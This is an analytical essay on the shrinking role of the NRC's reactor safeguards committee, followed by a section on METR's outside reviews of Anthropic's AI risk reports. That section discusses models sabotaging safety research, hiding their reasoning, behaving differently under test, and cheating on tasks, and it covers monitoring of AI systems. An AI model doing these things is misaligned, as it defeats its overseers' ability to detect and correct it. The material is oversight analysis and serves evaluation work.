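The figures on licensing time do not support the first complaint well, at least for the average case. The second, redundancy, is harder to judge. A second review is supposed to go over some of the same ground, and one that finds nothing new will always look redundant afterwards. The committee could not have known in advance that it would have something to say about Grand Gulf and not about the other five sites. But it is fair to call a full review redundant when the reactor is unchanged and the committee has already examined it several times. The industry could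 considerably strengthen its complaint about the burden by publishing what its members spend on these reviews, since the NRC apparently can't provide that figure.

Emche, Greenwald and colleagues (2023) describe in more detail what people find frustrating in *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors. They spent over 100 hours interviewing more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, former commissioners and former NRC staff. Interviewees overwhelmingly thought the committee could be a valuable part of the process, but all of them thought it needed to improve. A majority wanted shorter reviews that focused only on safety.

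Some of the resulting advice is about conduct in meetings. Emche and colleagues want members to explain briefly why they are asking a question and how it relates to the regulations. They do not want the committee to "criticize, badger, or undermine" people who cannot answer on the spot, or to let one member dominate a subject. They also want it to merge full and subcommittee meetings that cover the same material. But they blame the staff for part of the trouble, and say a meeting should be postponed if the staff do not deliver documents on time.

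These interviews are compatible with the Columbia figures, because a review that adds only two or three months to a seven-year process can still exhaust the engineers who sit through it. The interviews are better evidence of wasted effort, which the licensing dates don't show, but they don't measure how much effort is wasted or how often. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner then working at a law firm, co-wrote the Alliance's study. Richard Meserve, who chaired the NRC until 2003, co-wrote the Columbia study. The 2001 list of the committee's letters includes two replies to him, and he may value the committee's advice partly because he had relied on it himself. Both studies also propose changes to the law.

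The committee has already made some reviews shorter. After reviewing eight applications for licence renewal, it dropped the preliminary subcommittee meeting and spent less time on each application in the full committee. These changes reduced the time applicants and staff spent with the committee by two-thirds. It has also become more selective about optional work. According to an NRC record of a 2026 meeting, it declined to review guidance on materials for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant, because the document did not address "a unique, novel, or noteworthy topic".

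## Who decides what the committee reviews, 1961 to 2026

The committee now turns down work that is not "unique, novel, or noteworthy", largely because a presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum. The argument about who should choose its reviews is much older. The duty to publish covers only reviews that take place, so an agency that controls what its advisers review has less need to suppress their reports.

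### The 1962 amendment

The committee's workload had become a problem by 1960. The committee still reviewed every amendment to a permit or licence, and companies often needed amendments for small technical changes as they built and ran their reactors. In 1961 the AEC's staff and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy each studied the licensing system.

Bowen and colleagues summarise both studies. The AEC's staff wanted the committee to concentrate on the most significant or novel reactors and on broad principles of safety. They proposed dropping its review of an application whenever they found no substantial new safety issue. They also wanted the committee to wait for the staff's analysis, rely on it for most of its information, and hear from applicants only to clear up particular points. These changes would have saved work but made the committee depend on the staff, whose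 work it was checking.

The Joint Committee's staff agreed that there was duplication. Applicants had to satisfy the AEC and then present the same material to the committee. If the committee set conditions, applicants might have to prove to both the committee and a hearing examiner that they had met them. But the staff also noticed that no technically qualified body had the job of deciding which applications raised serious safety questions.

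At hearings in April 1962, Congress heard three views on who should decide what the committee reviewed. Frank Gifford, the committee's chairman, wanted it to have the chance to review all substantial changes. He didn't think anyone could yet judge the safety implications of even fairly small changes, but he said the members didn't want to examine every change "down to the thread of every nut and bolt".

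Loren Olson, an AEC commissioner, expected the amendment to change little. He thought the AEC would keep sending the committee everything and let the members sort it, because it got "a little something extra" that way. The amendment would only spare the committee a formal report when there was clearly no significant safety issue.

William Kennedy, counsel for General Electric's atomic products division, wanted to go further and let the committee decide whether to review an application at all, and whether to limit its review to particular questions. He said this discretion should "repose in the ACRS and not in the Commission" because the committee was meant to be a check on the staff. If the staff could decide when to be checked, people would doubt that the check worked. Kennedy was unlikely to be favoring the committee out of self-interest, since his company built reactors that had to pass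 its reviews.

In August 1962, Congress let the AEC decide which amendments the committee would review. Under the law, which still applies, the committee reviews an amendment only if the Commission "determines that such review is advisable". Reviews of new reactors remained compulsory. The law did not include Olson's assurance that the committee would still see everything.

### Two bills and a regulation

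By the early 1970s, companies were applying for new reactors much faster than before, and the AEC wanted to end the compulsory reviews of those applications too. In 1974 it sent Congress a bill that would have let the commissioners decide when the committee should review an application. In 1975, the NRC's first year, the NRC proposed letting the committee decide instead.

Under either bill, the committee could have skipped reviewing another copy of a familiar reactor, but only the AEC's bill would have let the commissioners keep a troublesome application from it. Congress passed neither bill. In 1979, Kemeny's inquiry revived the proposal to let the committee choose what to review, also without success.

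Meanwhile, the NRC added to the committee's work by regulation. A power reactor's first licence typically lasts 40 years, after which the owner can apply for another 20. No statute required the committee to review these renewals, but the NRC required it to review every one under 10 CFR 54.25. The first application arrived in 1998, and by July 2025 the NRC had approved 89 renewals, each with a committee review.

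### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on 23 May 2025. In it, he accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without properly weighing the drawbacks of having less nuclear power. The order sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and directs the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within a year.

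The order requires the committee's personnel and functions to be "reduced to the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations". It also requires the committee's licensing reviews to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", but does not specify who decides what is novel.

The committee began applying the Commission's instructions in June. According to ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025) on its July meeting, the Commission defined the statutory minimum as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The committee would no longer start reviews on its own initiative, and it would review the NRC's safety research and licence amendments and renewals only if the Commission told it to. The committee or the staff could ask the Commission to approve other reviews.

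This is a narrow reading of the law. Section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act says the committee shall advise on the hazards of "proposed or existing" reactors, but the committee would now need the Commission's permission in most cases to review existing ones. The Commission left some of that work in place, including reviews of first-of-a-kind power increases and the restart of Palisades.

The committee removed five licence renewals from its schedule: Perry in Ohio, Clinton in Illinois, Diablo Canyon in California, and second renewals for Dresden and Browns Ferry. It also dropped planned sessions on new digital controls at the Limerick plant, a draft guide to flood hazards, and the agency's work on artificial intelligence.

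10 CFR 54.25 still required the committee to review license renewals, so the NRC exempted Perry and Clinton from it. According to Bowen and colleagues, the NRC justified both exemptions by reasoning that following the president's order was in the public interest and therefore a special circumstance. The same reasoning would apply to any other renewal. Bowen and colleagues call it poor regulatory practice for an agency to keep exempting itself from its own rules, although they agree that most renewals no longer need an automatic review.

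### Palisades and Kemmerer

Palisades is the best example of what the committee can still do at an existing plant. Its subcommittee took up the restart in August 2025, and the full committee held the September meeting at which people from Michigan raised their concerns. The committee also said it would monitor the restart and early operation to make sure its findings remained valid. No statute guaranteed this review, which went ahead because the Commission wanted it.

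At Kemmerer in Wyoming, where the company TerraPower plans to build a sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium, the law did require a review. The committee had planned seven meetings on the construction permit. To fit the staff's aim of issuing the permit by the end of 2025, it cut them to three:

- In September it would cover parts of the siting studies and the company's use of risk assessment to shape the design.
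- In October it would cover the plant's structures and equipment.
- In November it would return to any novel issues from the first two meetings and to changes in the application since then.

NRC's *731st Special Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2025) announced an extra full committee meeting for 20 November, which the committee probably used to finish its report on Kemmerer.

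Three well-planned meetings may be as useful as seven loosely planned ones. However, the committee's vice chairman, David Petti, told the commissioners in June 2026 that many construction permit applications lack detailed analyses, even compared with those for older reactors. He expected the first operating licence reviews for new designs to be more intense, and perhaps to need more people to finish in 18 months. Some of the review time saved now may therefore be needed later, when a company has already built much of the plant.

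At the committee's July 2025 meeting, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the changes. He called the committee "the last bulwark" of independent reactor safety review in the United States and urged members to tell the Commission if they lacked enough time to consider a new design.

Lyman also complained that the public would lose access to discussions of draft regulations. The committee had held these in open subcommittee meetings for 50 years, he said, and would now hold them privately with the staff. This change came from a different order, Executive Order 14215 of February 2025, which subjected the NRC's actions to White House review and restricted what it could reveal about rules it was preparing. The NRC's *ACRS Procedures for Meetings* cites that order as the reason for changing how subcommittees work.

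The committee still publishes advice on new rules. In a July 2026 letter, which the NRC has posted, it supported a large proposed revision of the licensing, oversight and siting rules and gave detailed comments. But it now plans to write such letters only after a proposal is out for public comment, so outsiders see its view of the published text and miss the discussion of earlier drafts.

### How the committee screens its work

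The committee wrote a flow chart to decide what to review. The first test is whether the law or the Commission requires a review. If so, members look for the parts that are "unique, novel, and noteworthy". (The order says "novel or noteworthy". Taken literally, the committee's version is much stricter, though the members do not seem to insist on all three.)

ACRS's *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting at which the committee screened technical reports from reactor and fuel companies. It declined to review most of them, including a method for modelling how soil and buildings move together in an earthquake, which used well-established software. The committee agreed to review a report on chromium-coated fuel cladding because it was the first of its kind to come before the members and might matter for safety. Much of that report is proprietary, so most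 of the review will be closed to the public.

POLCA-T was a less obvious case. It is a Westinghouse computer model that predicts how boiling-water reactors behave in fast disturbances, including those in which the control rods fail to go in. The committee agreed in September 2025 to review its use for these events. Members were concerned that the method allowed some cladding to fail but did not model how the damaged fuel would then behave. Three of them met in November with the staff, who acknowledged the concern and said they were considering how their evaluation should describe the gap.

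In February the committee decided not to review the model after all, judging its methods neither novel nor significant for safety. It planned to raise the question of damaged fuel during work on a rule about more highly enriched fuel. This may be sensible, because the same question applies to other companies' models, but the NRC treated the committee's 1976 advice on Three Mile Island in much the same way. The minutes record the concern about POLCA-T, but the committee wrote no letter about it, so the staff had no formal advice to answer.

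### The June 2026 meeting

Three of the committee's leaders explained the new system to the commissioners at a public meeting on 5 June 2026, and the NRC has released a transcript. One specialist now reads a document and recommends whether the committee needs to review it, whereas previously every member might have read it to decide. The committee begins reviewing a new reactor as soon as the NRC accepts the application, alongside the staff's work, so that members can raise problems earlier.

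The commissioners were enthusiastic. Douglas Weaver, who had worked for both the NRC's staff and the industry, recalled that people used to see the committee as a gauntlet at the end of the process. The committee's chairman, Gregory Halnon, said it still reached independent conclusions, but within limits set by the law, the Commission and the executive order.

Commissioner David Wright asked whether focusing on novelty conflicted with judging the safety of the whole plant. Craig Harrington, another of the committee's leaders, accepted that it could. He said the members still consider how familiar parts contribute to the plant's safety but do not usually challenge the parts' technical details. They would look again at a familiar part if a company used it in a new way.

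This approach can miss familiar equipment that could cause a serious accident. The relief valve at Three Mile Island, for example, was not a novel device. Petti answered that members don't rely only on a list of new features, because they also start from basic safety functions, such as removing heat, and work down. That should help, but only if they examine each function in enough detail to notice that an ordinary valve matters.

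Halnon also said that members now often settle a single question with the staff in an hour-long phone call instead of a subcommittee meeting, which saves preparation and travel. But the public can attend at least part of most subcommittee meetings and cannot listen to these calls. Halnon acknowledged that much of the value of the committee's work never appears in a letter. Outsiders could still follow a good deal of that work in NuScale's case because it took place in meetings, but this will become harder as more of it moves into calls and closed sessions.

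### Fewer members, meetings and letters

The committee had 12 members in fiscal year 2023. ACRS's *737th Meeting* (2026), a July 2026 transcript, lists nine. The order may not explain the whole decline, because the committee had ten members in 2020 and the NRC was recruiting in 2026. Section 29 sets no minimum, so it would not prevent a much larger cut.

The full committee has met about as often as before. It held ten meetings in the 2023 fiscal year and, judging by the numbering of its meetings, another ten in the year after July 2025. Its subcommittees, however, do less preparatory work. Three subcommittees have replaced nine or ten. In 2023, subcommittees held nearly four meetings a month in total, but none met between the full committee's June and July meetings in 2025.

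The committee also writes less. In fiscal year 2023 it issued about two reports per full meeting. It completed one letter after its July 2025 meeting and none at its February 2026 meeting. Two meetings are too few to establish a new rate, but Halnon confirmed that both meetings and letters were declining. He warned the commissioners not to attribute the decline only to greater efficiency, because the committee had also finished several large projects. The committee had no useful measure of its own performance yet, and he planned to have observers compare its meetings with its stated aims later in the year.

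### The rule of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced that it would write the new limits into its regulations. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduces the announcement. In it, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the rule would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". Halnon said the rule reflected the committee's mission. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) listed the rule on 17 November, the day it was published.

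The fullest account of the rule is Gayed (2026), *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investment newsletter that welcomes the change. The rule deletes 10 CFR 54.25, along with similar requirements for renewing early site permits and design certifications. It ends reviews that the committee starts without the Commission's approval. It confines the committee's reports to equipment and structures that matter for safety, and excludes off-site emergency planning, physical security, routine radiation protection and siting questions unrelated to safety.

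The exclusion of emergency planning stands out because the committee once changed the rules on that subject. In 1966 it reported that the industry and the AEC had paid too little attention to planning for accidents, and according to Bowen and colleagues, that report eventually led to minimum requirements for emergency plans. Halnon had told the commissioners in June that members would follow radioactive material from an accident until it no longer endangered anyone, but would not review evacuation plans outside the site.

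Gayed also says the rule cuts back the NRC's 90-day deadline for answering the committee's rulemaking recommendations. If the rule removes both the deadline and the duty to answer, the NRC will answer its advisers mostly out of custom.

The savings on renewals are fairly small. Gayed estimates 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel for each of 85 expected renewals, or about 7,400 hours and $2 million in total. Ending the committee's three-yearly reviews of safety research would save 73,100 hours, about ten times as many. Each renewal review would take little more than two weeks of one person's time, though Gayed calls these reviews a bottleneck. The committee had also stopped doing them more than a year earlier.

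Who judges whether something is "truly novel or noteworthy" depends on the kind of application. When a company applies to build a new reactor, the committee must review the application, and in practice the members choose which parts to examine closely. They compare their list with the staff's in a short private meeting. Harrington said he knew of no disagreements so far, and that if one arose, the committee could pursue the subject on its own. For renewals and most other matters outside the statutory minimum, the Commission decides whether to involve the committee.

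The NRC issued the change as a direct final rule, which takes effect automatically unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. People can comment until 17 December 2026, and the rule should take effect on 1 February 2027. Adverse comments had not stopped the rule by early December, but they could still block all or part of it. NRC (2026) describes an earlier direct final rule that drew 11 comments. The agency found some of the comments about aircraft crashes significant and adverse, and withdrew part of that rule.

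### Who should make the choice

There is a good case for fewer automatic reviews. The committee has only a few part-time members, and routine renewals take time they could spend on proposed kinds of reactors that the NRC has much less experience with. A review without a clear purpose is probably not worth doing. Halnon recalled a renewal from his years in industry when a subcommittee chairman said he needed something to put in the report so that the committee would look as if it had done its job.

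Letting the Commission choose what the committee reviews is also less alarming than it may sound. The Commission has had this power over licence amendments since 1962, and the committee still reviewed power increases at Vermont Yankee and Browns Ferry while arguing with the staff about accident pressure. The commissioners are responsible for the whole agency, and advisers who set their own agenda may not notice when they have become a burden.

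Bowen and colleagues nevertheless want the committee to choose what it reviews. The commissioners lack its range of technical knowledge, so they would probably rely on the staff, some of whom might prefer to avoid scrutiny. Kennedy made this argument in 1962, and the committee's history supports it. For example, the AEC asked the committee to withhold its 1966 letter on core melting. Under the present rules, the committee would need the Commission's approval to begin a general study of a subject like this, though members could still raise it while reviewing a new reactor.

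The commissioners are also under more political pressure than they used to be. Bowen and colleagues report that the Trump administration fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, without cause, and that others told Congress they feared the same would happen to them. An administration official told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Department of Energy had already approved. Wright, then the chairman, confirmed this to Congress and said he had pushed back.

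When the regulation required the committee to review every renewal, the NRC had to issue written exemptions to skip its reviews at Perry and Clinton, and anyone could read and criticise the agency's reasons. Once the regulation is gone, the Commission can skip a review by doing nothing.

The committee's recent record suggests that it could be trusted to choose what it reviews. In February 2026 it declined most of the technical reports it screened. This is weak evidence of how it would behave with more freedom, because it was under pressure from the order, but it had begun to shorten its reviews before the order. Bowen and colleagues suggest something close to the NRC's 1975 bill. Under their proposal, the staff and the committee would meet early to discuss whether a review was worthwhile, and the committee would decide. For renewals, the default would be no review.

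### Proposals to change the law

Most of the recent proposals would let the NRC decide what the committee reviews or leave unclear who decides. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance would limit the committee to novel and safety-significant issues as the NRC directs. The proposed ACRS Reform Act of 2024 would let the NRC decide which applications raised such issues, and a separate draft bill would have the committee review only what the NRC refers to it. The Nuclear Energy Institute makes a narrower proposal, to end reviews of combined licences for designs the NRC has already approved. NRC regulations already direct the committee not to re-examine the design in those cases, so its review should mostly concern the site and other project-specific matters.

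*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) also favours focusing the committee on novel and high-risk issues. They wrote for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, which wants more nuclear power, but they warn that too much restructuring could slow the NRC down and damage public confidence. An earlier proposal from the same organisation and the Center for the National Interest would limit the committee to "new and novel applications only", but does not specify who would identify them.

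Idaho National Laboratory's proposal would affect publication most directly. It would delete section 182b and have the committee review only the applications referred to it. Section 182b also contains the duty to publish the committee's reports on reactor applications, so deleting it would remove that duty, whether or not the laboratory intended this. Those reports would then have only the weaker legal protection of the committee's other letters. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to reduce the committee to its statutory minimum. Deleting the section would lower that minimum, so the order would then also call for cutting the reviews of new reactors.

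## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 and 2026

Section 182b makes the committee's reports on reactor applications public whatever they conclude. No comparable law covers the reviews by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with Anthropic's permission. Anthropic had the right to stop publication of three of them altogether.

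### What a risk report argues

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for obligations it might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might act on their own, against its intentions, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

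METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains a summary of the argument. Anthropic listed nine ways in which a model might do serious damage, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research or tampering with its successors' training data. It argued that each contributed little risk, and it relied heavily on three general claims about the main model, Claude Opus 4:

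- The model was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

These claims work somewhat like the barriers in a reactor. Even if the model had a dangerous goal, it would still have to pursue that goal competently and unnoticed. But the claims can fail together, as a pressure vessel and a containment can. A model that was good at hiding its reasoning might also hide its goals from Anthropic's tests, so an error in the second claim would weaken the third.

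METR grades each major claim on whether Anthropic presented the evidence adequately, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. It rates problems as minor, significant or critical, and only a critical problem is severe enough to make METR disagree with the main conclusion. It found no critical problems in its first three reviews.

METR lists all five reviews on its website. They differ in how soon they followed the risk report and in what Anthropic could do to the text.

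| Review published | Subject | Time since the risk report | Anthropic's power over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Same day | Review before publication |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 days after the version METR first received | Redaction and veto |
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research, February 2026 report | More than two months | Redaction and veto |
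| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August 2026 report | 67 days | Redaction and veto |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August 2026 report | 83 days | Redaction |

### The pilot review

METR began its review of the pilot report on 20 August 2025, about ten weeks before publication. It received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own assessment would depend on.

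One item on the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Researchers can read this text for signs of bad intentions, but it is less useful if training has taught the model not to show them. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is probably the clearest case in the five reviews of an outside question improving the evidence. Nobody could have found the error just by reading the report, because Anthropic itself had been mistaken about how it trained the model.

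METR's other checks were more limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing behind its models had grown.

Anthropic had removed some technical details from the public report, mostly about how it trains its models and how they differ. METR found these redactions justified. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information about differences between models, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

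METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down. METR thought this was unlikely, and not very dangerous in a model with such limited abilities. It recommended that Anthropic keep better records of incidents, test its monitoring systems against known bad behaviour, and predict the performance of new models in advance so that surprises would stand out.

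Anthropic fixed many of the problems before METR published its review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. METR did not publish the earlier draft, so readers know roughly how much criticism METR removed but not what most of it was. Anthropic did not change METR's text and agreed to link to the review.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a recurring doubt about tests

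On 11 February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR reports that it saw the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It considered the redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

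METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had reservations about the evidence. Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals largely by placing the model in artificial situations, and METR worried that the model could recognise a test and behave differently. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On its own software tasks, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

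METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had given very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous abilities as they emerged. METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four general claims, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the assessment. METR also said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model.

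Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments, on whether the model could do a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR recommended that Anthropic use a more rigorous method than a small survey to rule out dangerous abilities, and that it expand monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 percent coverage to nearly 100 percent. METR also recommended setting aside some tests that Anthropic would never use to improve its models, because a model can learn to pass a familiar test without becoming better behaved in general.

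METR shared its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. In response, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues, along with another that it and Anthropic had already settled privately. This time METR published a review of each version and told readers to prefer the first. Anthropic's check before publication led METR to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor.

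### The survey of 16 employees

The survey became the main subject of the May 2026 review, which dealt with the danger that AI might automate scientific research, including research on AI itself. In its February 2026 risk report Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, doing this was very low. Its argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, known internally as an L4.
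2. It was therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research was the field Anthropic understood best, and could serve as an early proxy for other fields.
4. The risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

Anthropic had to rely mainly on the survey for the first step because the model had done too well on most of the tests for them to show its limits. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Three of the 16 employees at first called this likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

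METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* contains several objections to treating this result as evidence of very low risk. The simplest is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, which is not very low, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result as if they had all put it at 0.1 percent.

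METR also objected to the wording. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter tier in Anthropic's safety policy, and its first line said employees' answers would help rule that tier in or out. The label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". An employee who read this would know which answer the company expected.

Anthropic followed up only with the survey respondents whose answers implied more risk, and METR thought they might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no reason to believe the pressure had been strong, but it had read only summaries, and it rated the issue as minor. The issue arguably deserved a higher rating, because nearly a third of the respondents had initially given an answer that contradicted Anthropic's conclusion, and following up with them alone could only move the result toward that conclusion.

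Sixteen employees is also a small sample. By the rule of thumb that applies to reactor shutdowns, even if none of the 16 held the opposite view, about 3/16, or 19 percent, of similar employees could still hold it. The employees might also be wrong. METR's controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately, especially the upper limits of what a model can do when they have not used it for long.

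A better survey would still have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic gave no explicit reason for thinking that AI research would become dangerous to automate before other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably true but wanted to see the case for it. The second, more serious gap was that ruling out full automation does not rule out much faster AI progress. AI might still advance much faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction.

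METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but it had not shown this in its report. METR's agreement is weak evidence that Anthropic can tell whether a model is safe before releasing it, because the most persuasive evidence came after the release. By then Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

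METR suggested easy improvements to the survey: asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and either offering an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents give their own percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time and its spending on AI research.

### Why the May review has two versions

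One of the five employees Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had still counted them among the participants who did not believe the model met the threshold. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant had not directly answered and the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50 percent.

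One answer out of sixteen would hardly have changed the result. METR still called the issue significant, which seems right, since Anthropic had misreported the survey on which it primarily based its finding. The episode also shows the value of giving a reviewer access to unpublished information. Anyone could learn from the published description of the model that five employees had changed their answers, but METR needed private correspondence to learn that one of them had never given the answer Anthropic reported.

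METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and to restore the word "modest", which the report had left out when describing the improvements to the model's tools. Without that word, the employees seem to have ruled out more than the survey asked them about. Because METR expected both corrections, it sent Anthropic two reviews on 27 April. The original, which METR recommends, covers the report as it stood that day. The updated one leaves out both issues, so it lists four significant and three minor issues instead of five and four.

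This is a clear improvement on the pilot. If a reviewer discusses a draft with the developer and publishes only the final version, readers can't see what the developer got wrong or how the reviewer helped. Oddly, though, METR reported no problems in the updated review with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, on the assumption that Anthropic would make a correction it had not yet made. A footnote explains this, but someone who read only the summary could easily think the presentation had been sound from the start.

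It is unclear whether Anthropic ever corrected the public report. When METR (2026) published the reviews on 8 May, it said it expected the change, and neither organisation appears to have confirmed it since. METR had promised a further review if the new public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions, and its list of posts up to early November does not include one. METR would not have needed to write one if Anthropic made exactly the expected changes, or if it made none.

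Anthropic does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply to any of the five reviews. It answered METR in a shared Slack channel and by revising its drafts. The NRC staff answered the committee's doubts about NuScale in only one sentence, but that response was public and dated.

### Two sets of terms for one report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) contains eight main claims on this subject, up from three in the pilot. They include the claims that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards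 were somewhat likely to limit the damage even if it had. The section also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight", but it came out 67 days after the report, more than twice as long as METR had taken in March, when it had access to much more than the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change METR's conclusions.

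Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out different terms for the future. The company said it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, but that outsiders could examine the material and report their reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that the team had six members, with company hardware and workspace, and that Anthropic held no veto over publication. METR had said in March and May that it wanted to remove the general veto.

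Giving outside reviewers access carries some risk for a developer. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

METR's second review of the August report, on automated research, drew on far more material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data, which included measurements from several stages of training, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models.

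### Just under a factor of two

In February, Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate research. By August, it was also asking how much AI was speeding up research, a possibility METR had accused it of overlooking. METR may have influenced this change, but Anthropic was already monitoring for signs of acceleration before the May review.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. It has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and was giving her own view.)

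In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

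The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below the threshold, and the uncertainty was much larger than that. METR later judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Nobody could measure the pace in July precisely enough to be confident whether it was above or below two. As with the survey in February, Anthropic's public summary sounded more certain than the evidence justified.

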